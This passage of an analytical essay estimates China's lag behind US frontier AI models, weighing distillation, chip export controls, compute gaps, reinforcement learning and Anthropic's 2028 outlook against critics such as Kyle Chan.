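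DeepSeek researchers apparently estimated in October 2026 that the lag, then three to six months, could grow to nine if American companies stopped distillation completely, according to Parekh (2026) in *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, which cites The Information. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper limit but attributes the threat partly to export controls. An extra three to six months equals a 2.2- to 4.9-fold difference in effective compute. Distillation could therefore account for all of the 2.9-fold difference left over from the earlier calculation, though the researchers' estimate was informal.

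Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers told The Information that newer American models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text, which could help show that another model was trained on it. Chinese companies can still pay people to produce training data, but that is slower and more expensive.

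### Why a wide gap could show up late

The lag in 2026 doesn't yet reflect the November restrictions. Parekh reports that Moonshot, which depends heavily on data centres abroad, has abandoned a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If Chinese companies lose much of their rented capacity, the effect should appear mainly in the models they release in 2027 and later.

Asia Society doubts that restricting compute can preserve a lead, because by its figures China's lag shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening chip controls. That is a fair criticism of the controls as they were. But Chinese companies could still rent the restricted chips abroad during that period, and American companies had done less to stop distillation, so the shrinking lag is weak evidence about what happens without overseas rental or distillation.

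More compute can also help a laboratory improve its methods faster, whereas the earlier example assumed the same rate of improvement in both countries. Anthropic argues that a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more improvements. If the Chinese project's methods improved fourfold a year after the end of 2027, instead of sixfold, its delay in reaching the frontier's 2027 level would grow from 19 to 23 months. Laboratories can also learn methods from published research and from staff who join from other companies, which would reduce this disadvantage.

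Reinforcement learning may increase the value of compute further. A model has to generate many attempts at a problem before its developer can reward the good ones, and long attempts use a lot of computing power. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024. They link the speedup to the rise of reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The timing is uncertain because their method often detects accelerations that aren't real, with an average false positive rate of 38 percent in simulations.

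Even when the lag is small, one country may also be able to use its models much more widely than the other. If two countries have equally good models and devote the same share of their chips to running them, the one with 16 times as many chips can run about 16 times as many copies. It can then serve more customers and earn more money to spend on the next model. Spending already differs widely. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, as Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April.

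The number of copies would matter even more if the copies could do AI research. Rhodium Group says models can't yet build their successors without human help but may be getting close. It describes a dispute over whether such models would give the leading country a decisive advantage or improve AI gradually. If the advantage would be decisive, a compute gap that has put China only months behind could start to put it much further behind, and past estimates of the lag would be of little use in predicting this.

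### Anthropic's outlook for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. They would have to stop chip smuggling and Chinese access to foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and prevent distillation. In the paper's other scenario, governments don't act and Chinese models stay only a few months behind. These policies would benefit Anthropic commercially by weakening its Chinese competitors and protecting its models from copying.

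Anthropic gives no calculation for the range, but the conversion above offers a rough check. The paper cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China. If both countries' methods were equally good, that gap would correspond to a lag of only nine months. A 12-month lag would require a 24-fold gap in effective compute, and a 24-month lag would require an almost 600-fold gap.

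The lower half of Anthropic's range is still plausible if the compute gap between individual runs keeps widening. In the worked example, that gap reaches 89-fold at the end of 2028, which puts the Chinese project about 17 months behind. The difference between 10.5 and 6.5 months suggests that distillation or better use of chips now saves China four months. If that continued, the lag would be about 13 months. A two-year lead would probably require American methods to improve much faster than Chinese ones, perhaps through AI-run research.

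ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of being unwilling to consider evidence against its beliefs. Chan's scepticism is more specific. Chan agrees that distillation is serious and that export controls have slowed China in the near term, but calls the controls a partial solution that may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. Chan also argues that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, which have also made real advances in efficiency. For example, DeepSeek developed a more efficient way for models to process long texts, which Z.ai and other Chinese companies adopted.

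These advances help China reach a given level of ability sooner. They narrow the lag only if Chinese methods improve faster than American ones, and American laboratories can also use what Chinese companies publish. Calculations are less useful for answering Chan's other point, that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals and government than about having the most capable model. For much of that work, a model several months behind the frontier may be good enough.
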